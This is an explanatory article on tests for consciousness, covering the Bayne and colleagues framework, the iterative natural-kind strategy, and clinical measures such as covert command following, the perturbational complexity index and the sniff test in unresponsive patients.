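# Tests for Consciousness in Humans and Beyond: The C-Test Framework of Bayne and Colleagues

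## What a consciousness test is and why it is hard to validate

A consciousness test, or C-test, is a procedure that yields evidence on whether a person, an animal or some other system is conscious at the time of testing. Almost everyone agrees that healthy, awake adult humans are conscious, but researchers disagree about when consciousness begins in a fetus or an infant, how often it persists after severe brain injury, and how much of it remains during sleep, epileptic seizures and sedation. They also disagree about which animals are conscious, and whether consciousness could arise in artificial intelligence (AI) systems or in neural organoids, which are small three-dimensional cultures of nerve tissue grown from stem cells.

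In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024), Bayne, Seth and colleagues proposed a framework for consciousness tests. The review, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, has thirteen authors, most of them neuroscientists, psychologists or philosophers. Some helped to invent the tests it discusses. Its examples are the sniff test, the command-following test, the P300/P3b global effect test, the narrative comprehension test, the perturbational complexity index (PCI), the unlimited associative learning test and the AI consciousness test. Nobody has offered any of the seven as a test for every kind of system, and most are for humans only.

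There are both scientific and moral reasons to want tests for consciousness that apply beyond humans. Human experience may be only a small and unusual part of the range of possible forms of consciousness, and Bayne and colleagues compare a science of consciousness that studies only humans to a theory of the chemical elements based only on copper. The moral reasons arise because many philosophers hold that an entity's capacity to have experiences, or at least pleasant and unpleasant ones, affects how others ought to treat it.

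### What the tests are for

A C-test aims to detect phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A system has it if there is something it feels like to be that system. Intelligence, self-regulation and voluntary behaviour are different capacities, but a test may measure one of them if there is good reason to think it accompanies experience. In a later book chapter, *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, Negro and Mudrik compare this to inferring a fire from smoke (Liad Mudrik also co-wrote the 2024 review). They concede that researchers have not settled which cognitive abilities are a reliable sign of consciousness.

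A C-test in this sense assesses whether a system is conscious at the time of testing. A healthy adult under deep anaesthesia keeps the capacity for experience but may be having none, in which case a good test should come out negative. A negative result therefore leaves open whether the same system could be conscious under other conditions.

For Negro and Mudrik, a positive result on a C-test only has to justify more confidence that the system is conscious, even if it doesn't settle the question. A credence of 0.6 measures a person's uncertainty about whether the system is conscious, not how conscious it is.

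### Four dimensions

Bayne and colleagues describe each test along four dimensions. One is the target population, the kind of system the test applies to. Some tests may work only for humans, only for mammals, or only for AI, while a universal test would work for any system. In an interview about the review, featured on Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can we measure consciousness with Dr. Tim Bayne*, Bayne called a universal test the "holy grail" of the field and likened it to a thermometer that works on any substance.

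Specificity is the share of non-conscious systems that fail the test, so a highly specific test gives few false positives. Command following is the standard example of such a test. In its covert form, researchers ask a patient who cannot move to imagine some activity, then look for the matching brain activity. Clinicians already treat command following as a sign of consciousness. A possible exception is the epileptic absence seizure, during which some people still obey simple commands. But it is unclear whether these people are fully unconscious, and the movements they make are overlearned ones, such as walking or clenching a fist.

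Sensitivity is the share of conscious systems that pass. Command following probably has much lower sensitivity than specificity, because a conscious patient may not hear or understand the instruction. When a test has high specificity but low sensitivity, passing is strong evidence of consciousness, while failing is only weak evidence of its absence. If the test instead has high sensitivity but low specificity, only a failure is informative.

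The remaining dimension is rational confidence, or how well justified the estimates of sensitivity and specificity are. Everyday judgements that another adult human is conscious are at the top of this scale, and tests whose results are only suggestive are at the bottom. Bayne and colleagues doubt that any test for systems very unlike humans will come near the top soon.

### Why the same result can mean different things

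Sensitivity and specificity combine into a single number, the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is if the system is conscious than if it is not. For a pass,

likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity).

A ratio above 1 is evidence for consciousness, a ratio below 1 is evidence against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 is not evidence either way. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, use such ratios to weigh signs of consciousness in AI systems. Following the 2024 review, they stress that a test's ratio applies to a particular population and may differ in another.

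Suppose, using invented figures, that 25% of conscious but unresponsive patients pass a command-following test and only 2% of unconscious patients do. Suppose also that developers have trained a family of chatbots to obey instructions, so that 95% of them pass whether or not they are conscious. Passing would then be evidence of consciousness in the patients but not in the chatbots.

| Command following (invented figures) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ratio for a pass | Ratio for a failure |
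|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unresponsive patients | 0.25 | 0.98 | 12.5 | 0.77 |
| Chatbots trained to obey | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |

A doctor who starts out 20% confident that a patient is conscious should be about 76% confident if the patient passes the test and about 16% confident if the patient fails. For a chatbot, someone who starts at 20% should stay at 20% after either result. The test is far more sensitive for chatbots than for patients, but it provides no evidence about whether a chatbot is conscious, because training makes chatbots follow commands either way.

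Rational confidence needs its own dimension because a modest error about how often unconscious patients pass can change the conclusion. In the patient example, if the true specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.98, the likelihood ratio for a pass would fall from 12.5 to 2.5, and the doctor's probability that the patient is conscious would fall from 76% to 38%.

Some systems cannot take certain tests. A computer, for example, cannot take the sniff test because it has no nose. Chandaria and colleagues assign a ratio of 1 in such cases, so that nobody mistakes a missing measurement for a negative one. The chatbots' ratio is 1 for a different reason, because they can be tested but a rival explanation accounts for the result equally well.

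### The validation problem

Nobody knows the real figures for either row of the table. A laboratory measures the sensitivity of an infection test by running it on people known from some other method to be infected, and its specificity by running it on people known to be free of the infection. There is no such second method for consciousness in the disputed populations. If there were, as Bayne and colleagues remark, C-tests would be unnecessary. Tim Bayne and the philosopher Nicholas Shea had already described this difficulty in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds* (2020), where they call it the "validation challenge".

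The consensus cases help with only part of validating a test. Researchers can measure its sensitivity by running it on awake adults who report their experiences and counting how many pass. Specificity is harder to measure, even in humans, because it requires people who are certainly unconscious, and there is debate about how much experience persists in sleep and under sedation. Researchers can safely assume that spoons and shoes are unconscious, but a test that correctly fails them might still pass an unconscious patient.

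Bayne and Shea reject the idea of treating everyday signs of consciousness, such as verbal report and deliberate action, as the gold standard and accepting any new measure that correlates with them. They give two reasons. First, newborns and many brain-injured patients cannot give those signs, so there is nothing to correlate with in the cases that matter. Second, a measure justified only by its correlation with the everyday signs could never be used to correct them, although they are surely fallible.

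Cognitive scientists use "valid" in several senses. Construct validity is how well a test measures consciousness itself rather than something closely related, such as the ability to report. Content validity is how fully it covers every aspect of the phenomenon, including what kind of experience the system is having. Criterion validity is how well it predicts a relevant outcome. Face validity is how well its results match ordinary judgements about who is conscious.

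Criterion validity looks the easiest to establish. For brain-injured patients, the natural outcome to predict is recovery, but recovery is an imperfect guide to whether a patient was conscious when tested. A patient who wakes up in June may have been unconscious when tested in March. For infants, animals and AI systems, it is much less clear what outcome a test should predict.

Opinions divide most over face validity. Negro and Mudrik describe the philosopher Liz Irvine's argument that one proposed test of animal consciousness must be invalid because the worm *C. elegans* passes it. Someone with less faith in intuition could take the same result as evidence that the worm is conscious. People who build models of consciousness also rely on intuition. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) presents a statistical model for estimating the probability of consciousness in different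 systems. Because there are no known answers to check the model against, its builders looked at whether it gave plausible results for familiar cases, such as high confidence for humans and low confidence for the early chatbot ELIZA. This check can reveal serious flaws in the model but cannot confirm its estimates for the cases in between.

If we use intuitions about disputed cases to choose tests for consciousness, it would be circular to then use those tests to settle the same cases. Negro and Mudrik suggest relying on intuition only where doubt would be unreasonable. This avoids the circularity but leaves no standard for judging how well tests work in the contested populations. Any strategy for validating C-tests has to supply that standard. Bayne and colleagues consider three strategies and allow that more than one may support the same test.

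### Redeploying an accepted test

The redeployment strategy is to present a new test as a variant of one that people already trust. Doctors accept that a patient who squeezes a hand on request is conscious. If a scanner detects another patient following a request only in imagination, the same reasoning should apply, because only the way the patient responds has changed.

This argument works well for patients, and it needs no theory of consciousness. But the new test must be a true variant of the old one, so that the brain activity comes from following the instruction and is not an automatic response to hearing the words. Even then, the argument doesn't justify trusting command following as a sign of consciousness in a chatbot, because that trust developed from its use with humans.

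Redeployment also takes the established practice for granted. It provides no reason to think that command following indicates consciousness in the first place, although Bayne and colleagues are not sure that anyone needs to supply one. Someone who wanted a reason could look for independent evidence of the link, or could define being conscious as following commands reliably. The definition would make validation easy, but without further argument it would replace the original question with a different one. Bayne and Shea raise this objection to a similar proposal, which replaces the question of consciousness with questions about how a system shares information internally and monitors its own states. Both are easier to measure, but the proposal needs an argument that they capture what people were asking about.

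### Deriving a test from a theory

The theory-based strategy is to justify a test by appealing to a theory of consciousness. If a well-supported theory implies that a certain feature goes with experience, the evidence for the theory also supports a test for that feature. Supporters of the global effect test have appealed to global workspace theory, according to which a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a "workspace" that makes it available across the brain. The PCI was first inspired by integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a system's internal structure of causes and effects. Unlike redeployment, this strategy could in principle be used for any system the theory covers, and it could provide grounds for overruling everyday judgement.

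The first difficulty is choosing a theory. Bayne and colleagues cite a count of at least 22 theories that researchers take seriously, and they see the number growing. Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, think convergence is unlikely because the theories do not share a conception of what they are meant to explain. They cite a review of the literature from 2007 to 2017 that found at least 29 theories, each with its own working definition or conception of consciousness. They note that physicists have also had to work with conflicting models of the atomic nucleus, but agreed on what to measure and how.

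One proposed remedy is to combine many tests and weight each by how much support its parent theory has among researchers. Bayne and colleagues find this useful for pooling results but doubt that it would bring agreement on any particular test. The disagreement may matter less for some tests. Negro and Mudrik point out that the PCI is now accepted more for its practical success with patients than for its basis in integrated information theory, and that people who reject the theory can accept the test. In that case, though, the test's validation comes from something other than the theory that inspired it.

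A second difficulty is that most theories describe adult humans, and it is often unclear what they imply for anything else. Global workspace theory gives a detailed account of the human workspace but does not yet specify what would count as one in an octopus or a computer, such as how many subsystems it must serve or how much information it must carry. If the criteria are strict and modelled on humans, the test may detect only human consciousness. *Consciousness at sea* describes the risk in both directions: a theory that requires language or a mammalian cortex rules out most animals by definition, while integrated information theory allows nonhuman systems to count as conscious before anyone has gathered evidence about them.

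The third difficulty is circularity. A theory of consciousness needs evidence, and one source of evidence is correct predictions about which systems are conscious. Checking those predictions requires C-tests. If the tests are based on the theory, the justification for each depends on the other.

Bayne and colleagues consider two replies. One is that a theory can be validated on the consensus cases alone, which need no contested test, and then used to support tests elsewhere. They doubt that this works, because the step from consensus cases to the rest would still need a justification. Chopra (2026), in *AI Consciousness Requires Validated Models of Human Consciousness*, is more hopeful. Chopra argues that all empirical science involves this sort of circularity, and that extending a theory beyond humans is justified once it has made surprising predictions about humans that turn out true. Chopra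 compares this to finding water on a distant planet. Chemists learn on Earth which pattern of light indicates water, then look for that pattern in the planet's light. But the comparison assumes that consciousness has the same basis in a brain and in a computer, which is in dispute. Nobody yet has grounds for this comparable to chemists' grounds for thinking that water is the same substance everywhere.

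The other reply accepts the circle but denies that it is vicious. Theory and tests can develop together, each correcting the other as results come in. This is plausible only if the results can sometimes contradict the theory, and a formal analysis by Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel suggests that such a balance is hard to strike. *Falsification and consciousness* starts from the usual assumption that experimenters infer consciousness independently of the theory they are testing. Kleiner and Hoel prove that, under this assumption, for any current neuroscientific theory that passes an experiment there is some other physical system on which it would have failed. Giving up independence altogether doesn't solve the problem, because if a theory determines how experimenters recognise consciousness, their results can hardly contradict it. For theory and tests to correct each other, theory must be able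 to revise the measures without wholly controlling them.

Bayne and colleagues build on this second reply. As long as there is no consensus on a theory of consciousness, they prefer a third strategy, the iterative natural-kind strategy. It treats consciousness as a real grouping in nature and validates tests against one another, beginning with people whose consciousness nobody doubts.

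## The iterative natural-kind strategy, step by step

Researchers using the iterative natural-kind strategy start with measures of consciousness that people already trust, look for other measures that agree with them, and try to find out why they agree. The explanation can then justify correcting any of the measures, including the original ones. The philosophers Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne proposed studying consciousness this way in a 2010 paper on the vegetative state, in which patients are awake at times but show no sign of awareness. Shea worked out the method in more detail in *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind* (2012), and Bayne and Shea defended it against objections in a 2020 paper. The 2024 review added a procedure for carrying tests from one population to the next. A follow-up letter, *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues,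 2024), shortened the name to INKS.

A natural kind is a grouping that exists in nature whether or not anyone finds it useful. Samples of gold share a colour and a softness because they share an atomic structure, so what a chemist learns from one sample holds for the next. Bayne and Shea define the term broadly: features form a natural kind if they occur together more often than chance would predict, and for a single reason. That reason may be a shared inner structure, as with gold, or a common ancestor, as with members of a species. Natural kinds can have borderline cases, so the strategy doesn't assume that every system is either definitely conscious or definitely not. It would also work if consciousness were non-physical but always accompanied some physical kind.

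### Hepatitis and the thermometer

Doctors once diagnosed hepatitis from jaundice, fever, the patient's history and an examination of the abdomen. Bayne and Shea describe how researchers looked for patterns in these cases. One form of the disease came in outbreaks that suggested transmission from faeces to mouth. Another had a longer incubation period and no obvious chain of transmission, and researchers later connected it with blood transfusions. Researchers searched for the causes of these patterns and found the hepatitis A and B viruses, and later hepatitis C. Doctors still use the symptoms as a rough guide, but they now test for the viruses, and a virus test can overrule a diagnosis based on symptoms.

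The thermometer is a closer parallel to a consciousness test, because its inventors had no better instrument to check it against. Mckilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, gives a simplified history, following the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang. People first judged temperature by touch. Experimenters noticed that things that felt hotter also made fluid in a vial expand more, and the best explanation was that a single property, temperature, caused both effects. They could then use the fluid where touch was useless, as with boiling water, and trust it over touch when the two disagreed. Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration". It corrected some judgments made by touch and kept others. As Bayne and colleagues point out, thermometers agree with touch that boiling water is hotter than ice.

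Shea shows that researchers can use people's reports to find a new test, and then let the test overrule reports, without contradicting themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people report seeing a faint image. A new test agrees with 950 of the reports, all of which are correct, and disagrees with the other 50, of which 45 are wrong. The reports are right 95.5% of the time, which is why they could support the new test. But when a report and the test disagree, the test is right 90% of the time.

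Mckilliam describes how researchers might correct a report about mental imagery. When people who report mental images imagine something, it affects their pupil size and influences which picture they see first when each eye receives a different one. Frightening stories also scare them more than they scare people who report no imagery. If someone reported mental images but showed none of these effects, the best explanation might be that the report was wrong.

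### From the consensus cases outward

Bayne and colleagues illustrate their procedure with five imaginary tests. In stage 1, researchers give tests 1 to 4 to the consensus population. The results correlate well, so the researchers are fairly confident in all four tests.

In stage 2, the researchers start by assuming that this confidence carries over to three neighbouring populations. These might be sleeping adults, unresponsive patients or infants, depending on how one measures closeness to the consensus cases. They also introduce test 5, which they could not use on the consensus population, and check which tests agree. In the example, tests 2 and 4 agree with each other in all three new populations. In one of these populations, tests 1 and 3 no longer agree, and test 5 agrees with none of the other tests.

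In stage 3, the researchers revise their confidence in every test, both for the new populations and for the consensus population. The pattern in the example favours tests 2 and 4. If test 3 stops agreeing with the others in people who cannot respond, its earlier agreement may have come from something other than consciousness that awake adults share, such as the ability to follow instructions. The researchers then use the revised confidence levels as the starting point for populations one step further from the consensus population. Intuition becomes a less reliable guide with each step, but the remaining tests will have been checked in more populations.

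Stage 1 is harder than the example suggests, because tests can correlate only if their results vary, and healthy awake adults are all conscious. The variation has to come from what they are conscious of. Shea cites experiments in which people hear a tone and feel a puff of air on the eye. If the puff comes shortly after the tone has ended, people seem to learn to blink at the tone only if they can report the connection between the two. They can learn to blink without being able to report it when the puff comes while the tone is still sounding. Learning across the gap is therefore a possible mark of consciousness, and researchers can check whether it correlates with other marks.

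But evidence that a person is conscious of a particular connection is not necessarily evidence about whether a patient is conscious at all. Comparing waking with sleep or anaesthesia addresses that question more directly, but whether sleeping or anaesthetised people are conscious is also disputed.

The review gives no formula for the revisions in stage 3. Dezhi Luo, a doctoral student at University College London who is developing a toy formal model of the strategy, describes it as influential but still largely conceptual. The strategy does not yet specify how to represent populations, evidence or the similarity between populations.

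### When two tests disagree

Suppose an unresponsive patient imagines playing tennis on request but shows no sign of following a story. Bayne and colleagues would first ask whether the failure is informative, since the patient may be unable to hear the story. If the story test was suitable for the patient, either the pass was a false positive or the failure was a false negative. To decide which, they would consider how reliable each test is in this population and similar ones.

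In this example with invented figures, test A is the command-following test from earlier, with a likelihood ratio of 12.5 for a pass, and test B is the story test, with a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.95. The likelihood ratio for failing B is the share of conscious patients who fail divided by the share of unconscious patients who fail, or 0.60 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.63. If the initial probability that the patient is conscious is 0.5, the odds are 1 to 1. Passing A raises the odds to 12.5 to 1, and failing B then lowers them to about 7.9 to 1.

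| Evidence (invented figures) | Ratio for the latest result | Probability of consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | – | 0.50 |
| Patient passes A | 12.5 | 0.93 |
| Patient then fails B (sensitivity 0.40) | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Same failure, if B's sensitivity is only 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Same failure, if 90% of conscious patients who pass A also pass B | 0.11 | 0.57 |

The failure on B makes little difference, because most conscious patients fail it too. If later data lowered the estimate of B's sensitivity to 0.10, the failure would matter even less, and the probability would return to about 0.92. The same revision would make a pass on B weaker evidence of consciousness, lowering its likelihood ratio from 8 to 2. Revising a test in stage 3 can therefore change the verdict on a patient even if the patient is not retested.

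Researchers risk counting evidence twice because they have to use other tests to help estimate B's sensitivity in patients. If they treat everyone who passes A as conscious, and then lower their estimate of B's sensitivity because many of those people fail B, they have assumed in advance that B is wrong whenever the two tests disagree.

Except in the last row, the table assumes that the tests err independently, meaning that among conscious patients, those who pass A are no more likely than the rest to pass B, and the same is true among unconscious patients. This assumption may well be false, since both tests require the patient to understand speech. If 90% of the conscious patients who pass A also pass B, a conscious patient would rarely produce this mixed result, and the probability would fall to 0.57.

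Shared errors also make agreement between tests seem like stronger evidence than it is. Passing both tests would raise the probability to 0.99 if their errors were independent, but it would stay at 0.93 if everyone who passed A also passed B. Bayne and colleagues therefore want tests that work in different ways, since these are less likely to go wrong for the same reasons.

### Reasoning before there is a theory

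Mckilliam (2024), in *Natural kind reasoning in consciousness science*, argues that researchers should not wait for a theory of consciousness before improving their measures. Testing rival theories without agreed measures may drive their supporters further apart. Mckilliam (2025) explains that an experiment that could decide between two theories is likely to involve a case where it is uncertain whether an experience is present. Each side can then reasonably interpret the result in light of the theory it already prefers, and both may become more confident. Thermometry suggests an alternative, because experimenters had useful thermometers before the chemist Joseph Black clearly distinguished heat from temperature.

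Davoody Beni (2026), in *The flawed logic of theory-free natural kind reasoning*, objects that this proposal contradicts itself. Moving from several agreeing measures to a common cause is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. Davoody Beni argues that such inferences always depend on existing theoretical frameworks, so a method that uses them cannot be theory-neutral.

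The objection refutes any claim that the approach makes no theoretical assumptions. But Mckilliam, in *Do Mechanisms Matter for Inferences About Consciousness?*, grants that the approach is "not entirely neutral" and identifies two assumptions behind it. One is that people's judgements about their own experience are not wildly unreliable. The other is that the line between conscious and unconscious things is real, like the line between living and non-living things and unlike the line between what is cool and what isn't. Neither assumption favours global workspace theory or integrated information theory, and that is the neutrality researchers need to escape the deadlock between theories.

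The philosopher Jonathan Birch's label "theory-light" fits the strategy better than "theory-neutral" because Bayne and colleagues expect theoretical considerations such as simplicity and explanatory power to guide the revision of tests. Davoody Beni's point still matters when supporters of rival theories would disagree about which explanation is best. *Kinds Without Structure Are Blind; Structure Without Kinds Is Empty* (2026) proposes supplementing the search for a natural kind with a search for structures that stay the same across cases.

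### Is consciousness a natural kind?

The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2018 that researchers do not agree enough about the signs of consciousness for the strategy to get started. Almost everyone accepts an explicit report of awareness, but researchers have long disagreed about much else, and their initial choice of evidence could affect how many kinds they find. Bayne and Shea reply that most researchers also accept intentional behaviour and memory of past events as signs of consciousness. Because the strategy keeps adding new signs, they expect groups with different starting points to move towards the same underlying kind, if there is one, though they admit that this is not guaranteed.

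Mckilliam's 2025 paper gives a reason to worry, using Newton's method for finding where a curve crosses zero. The method turns a guess *x* into a better one by following the slope of the curve:

next guess = *x* − *f*(*x*) ÷ *f*′(*x*).

If the curve crosses zero only once, a reasonable first guess will usually lead to that crossing. But the curve *f*(*x*) = *x*² − 1 crosses zero at both 1 and −1. A first guess of 0.1 leads to 1, while a first guess of −0.1 leads to −1, so a small disagreement about the first guess produces a large disagreement about the result.

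Consciousness research may be in this position. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual part of the brain say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they do better than chance when guessing what is there. Researchers who put more weight on the reports conclude that this vision is unconscious. Phillips thinks it is conscious but degraded, and that the patients are too cautious in reporting it. Starting the iterative procedure from the reports could lead researchers to a mechanism for sharing information or self-monitoring, while starting from the successful guesses could lead them to a mechanism for perception. Mckilliam suggests that researchers may agree more than they seem to about starting with people's own judgements, but calls this speculative. Phillips's objection therefore remains open, and its strength depends on how many distinct mechanisms there are to find.

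Peter Carruthers, another philosopher, objects that words for conscious states do not work like "water". Even before anyone knew chemistry, people used "water" for whatever the stuff in lakes and rivers really was, but they use words for conscious states to refer to the felt qualities themselves, not to some underlying kind. Bayne and Shea answer that this is a false contrast, since the felt quality might itself be a natural kind. They add that the strategy depends on what consciousness is, whatever people intend when they use the word. Some philosophers go further than Carruthers and claim that having an experience reveals its nature. Bayne and Shea reply that even if feeling pain reveals that pain is bad, it doesn't reveal that pain is not a natural kind. These replies seem sufficient, though they leave open whether consciousness is a natural kind, which is a question for research rather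 than conceptual analysis.

Liz Irvine argues that no natural kind corresponds to "consciousness". Bayne and Shea accept that the strategy could not work if she were right, but consider the question open. Pursuing the strategy is a way of finding out, since Shea allows that the marks of consciousness may fall into one cluster, two or many. Researchers first treated hepatitis as one disease and later distinguished several, and medicine benefited. If consciousness divided in the same way, researchers might need a different test for each kind. *Pluralism within limits* considers the possibility that distinct brain mechanisms underlie conscious experience. It suggests calling consciousness a "scientific" kind instead of a natural one, provided the mechanisms are finite in number and systematically ordered.

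Taylor (2022), in *Consciousness as a natural kind and the methodological puzzle of consciousness*, describes a situation in which the strategy would give the wrong answer. The puzzle in the title is how to distinguish consciousness from cognitive access, which makes information available for purposes such as speech and deliberate action. Suppose that "consciousness" covers two natural kinds, just as "jade" covers two minerals. One kind is activity in the global workspace, which always involves access, and the other is feedback loops in the visual areas of the brain, which can occur without it. Suppose also that researchers have mistakenly classified all the effects of the feedback loops as unconscious.

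Such mistakes are possible. In one experiment, researchers flash a word such as HOSPITAL and ask people to complete HOS- with any other word. Researchers usually conclude that people who still answer HOSPITAL did not consciously see it. But these people may have consciously seen it and lacked the confidence to rule it out. Offering money makes people better at avoiding the flashed word, which supports this interpretation.

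In Taylor's scenario, researchers would trace all the accepted marks of consciousness to the workspace and wrongly conclude that there is no experience without access. Further research would not correct this mistake, because they would look for new marks only among the effects of the workspace. Accepting every possible mark from the start could also mislead them, because some might have nothing to do with consciousness.

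A defender could reply that a method need only work in favourable conditions. Taylor answers that both suppositions are realistic, so the strategy should cope with them. The 2024 version lets researchers add tests that do not come from the kind they have already found, such as test 5 in the example. This may not be enough, because a test that detected the feedback loops could conflict with the established tests and so lose credibility.

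The scenario weakens negative C-test results more than positive ones. In Taylor's example, activity in the workspace really is a form of consciousness, so passing a test for it would still be good evidence of experience. Failing would be weaker evidence that experience is absent than researchers believed, because some of those who failed would be having experiences without access.

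## Testing unresponsive patients, newborns and fetuses

Brain-injured patients, infants and fetuses come early in the strategy because they are human, so researchers need to change a test less to use it on them. An injured adult was once plainly conscious and may have lost either consciousness or only the means of showing it. A newborn may have a healthy brain but has never reported an experience. Bayne and colleagues note that newborns are closer to healthy adults than adult octopuses are by some measures, but that octopuses might be closer by others.

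Doctors use behaviour to classify patients who have come out of a coma. Patients who are awake but show no sign of awareness have unresponsive wakefulness syndrome (UWS), the newer name for the vegetative state. Patients in a minimally conscious state (MCS) show slight and inconsistent but clear signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes. Doctors call the state MCS plus if the patient can also obey commands or speak intelligibly, and MCS minus if not. Patients have emerged from MCS once they can use everyday objects properly or answer simple yes-or-no questions. The standard bedside examination is the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, which has 23 items. Because doctors diagnose UWS from behaviour, a patient with the diagnosis may still be having experiences.

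### Imagining tennis

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues examined a 23-year-old woman who was in a vegetative state five months after a brain injury. They asked her to imagine playing tennis, and then to imagine walking through her home, while a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner tracked blood flow in her brain. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* reports that the two tasks increased blood flow in different regions, much as they did in healthy volunteers. This resemblance counts as a pass. Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might trigger such activity automatically. Owen's team replied that the activity lasted for the full 30 seconds of each task, far longer than they would expect from an automatic response to a word.

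*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 353 adults at six centres. Researchers gave the patients such tasks during fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, or both. Of the 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25%) passed at least one test. But 101 of the 241 were in MCS minus, so they had already shown some sign of consciousness. Of the other 140, who were in a coma or had UWS, 28 (20%) passed.

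The test also missed most of the patients who could follow commands at the bedside. Only 43 of those 112 patients (38%) passed. Even among healthy volunteers, pass rates ranged from 70% to 100% across studies. The tasks require patients to concentrate for minutes at a time, and the researchers set strict statistical thresholds to avoid false positives. The low pass rates support Bayne and colleagues' view that the test has low sensitivity.

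These figures give a rough estimate of how many conscious patients the test misses. If the test detected 38% of the conscious patients in the coma and UWS group, and no unconscious patient passed, a 20% pass rate would mean that about half the group was conscious (0.20 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.53). Nobody has confirmed either assumption. The pass rate among patients without visible responses also ranged from 2% to 45% across the six centres, which recruited and tested patients differently.

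### Measuring the brain's response to a pulse

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) does not require the patient to hear, understand or do anything. Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced the method. A coil on the head sends a magnetic pulse into the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and EEG electrodes record the first 300 milliseconds of the response. Software estimates which places in the cortex responded and when. It records the result as a grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each place and a column for each moment. A compression algorithm, similar to those that shrink computer files, then counts the distinct patterns needed to rebuild the grid:

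PCI = *c* × log₂ *L* ÷ (*L* × *H*).

Here *c* is the number of patterns, *L* is the number of entries in the grid, and *H* measures how evenly the grid is divided between ones and zeros. Dividing by *H* adjusts for how much of the cortex responded. A large random grid scores close to 1, and a highly repetitive one scores close to 0.

The index is low if the pulse affects only a small area or if it affects many areas that all respond alike. One volunteer scored 0.51 while awake. In deep sleep, a pulse of the same strength produced a brief local response and a score of 0.21. A stronger pulse set off activity across the cortex, but the score was only 0.23 because the regions responded in much the same way.

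In 32 healthy people, Casali found values of 0.44 to 0.67 when they were awake and 0.12 to 0.31 during deep sleep or anaesthesia with any of three drugs. Six patients with UWS scored within the range for sleep and anaesthesia. Two patients with locked-in syndrome, who were conscious but could communicate only with their eyes, scored within the waking range.

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, chose a cut-off of 0.31 using 150 people who could report whether they had been conscious. Some had been dreaming or under the anaesthetic ketamine, which can leave people unresponsive but still having experiences. The cut-off separated the conscious from the unconscious cases without error. This result somewhat overstates the index's accuracy, because the researchers chose the cut-off to fit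 the same people. Some of those who reported no experience may also have forgotten one. Still, the dreamers and ketamine users are important evidence that the index tracks something other than responsiveness.

The researchers then applied the cut-off to patients who could not communicate. Of the 38 patients in MCS, 36 (94.7%) scored above it, as did 9 of the 43 patients with UWS (21%). Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues obtained similar results in Moscow with the same cut-off (*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, 2020).

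| Test and study | Patients with UWS who passed | Patients in MCS who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Covert command following, Bodien and colleagues | 28 of 140 (20%), including coma | 58 of 178 (33%) |
| PCI, Casarotto and colleagues | 9 of 43 (21%) | 36 of 38 (95%) |
| PCI, Sinitsyn and colleagues | 4 of 11 (36%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |

The Moscow study was not fully independent. Two of its authors had also worked on the 2016 study, and one of them helped analyse the data, though without knowing the patients' diagnoses. Marcello Massimini, a senior figure in the development of the PCI and a co-author of the 2024 review, has a commercial interest. He says in the review that he is a co-founder and shareholder of Intrinsic Powers, a company set up to develop a device for detecting consciousness in patients.

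A low PCI is more informative than a failed imagery task, but it can also mislead. A pulse to damaged cortex may produce no measurable response, so researchers try several sites and use the highest score. In Moscow, half the patients could be tested at only one site, which may have lowered some scores.

Most PCI studies have involved patients weeks or months after their injury, but doctors and families often have to decide about life support within days. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* (Fecchio, Schreier and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient in intensive care whose other assessments, including command-following tests, suggested UWS, but whose brain response to the magnetic pulse indicated possible consciousness. This single case shows that PCI can be used in intensive care, but not how accurate it is there.

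### Smells, stories and broken patterns

The sniff test relies on people inhaling less air through the nose when they notice a smell. Anat Arzi and colleagues tested it on 43 patients in *Olfactory sniffing signals consciousness in unresponsive patients with brain injuries* (2020). They held pleasant and unpleasant odours, such as shampoo and rotten fish, under the patients' noses and measured the airflow through a tube. A patient passes by inhaling less than with plain air. The 2024 review mistakenly cites the European Union's data protection regulation for this test.

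As a group, patients in MCS inhaled less when there was an odour, while patients with UWS did not. A patient can pass the test without distinguishing pleasant smells from unpleasant ones. *Integrating olfactory assessments in consciousness disorders* reports that only about 12.9% of patients in MCS responded differently to the two.

Arzi and colleagues had already found that sleeping people also sniff less deeply at unpleasant odours, without waking up, so the response may not require consciousness. *New Behavioral Signs of Consciousness in Patients with Severe Brain Injuries* describes an fMRI study in which odours activated the primary smell areas in 15 of 26 patients with UWS and in all seven patients in MCS, which suggests that patients with UWS often process smells.

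The narrative comprehension test requires patients only to follow a story. In 2014 Lorina Naci and colleagues showed healthy volunteers a short Alfred Hitchcock film in a scanner. Activity in the frontal and parietal regions of the volunteers' brains rose and fell together as the plot became more or less demanding to follow. A patient passes if activity in the same regions follows a similar pattern. One of the two unresponsive patients tested passed, after 16 years without responding to anyone. This is striking evidence about that patient, because it is hard to see how a brain could track the suspense in a film without understanding it, but two patients are too few to estimate how often unresponsive patients would pass.

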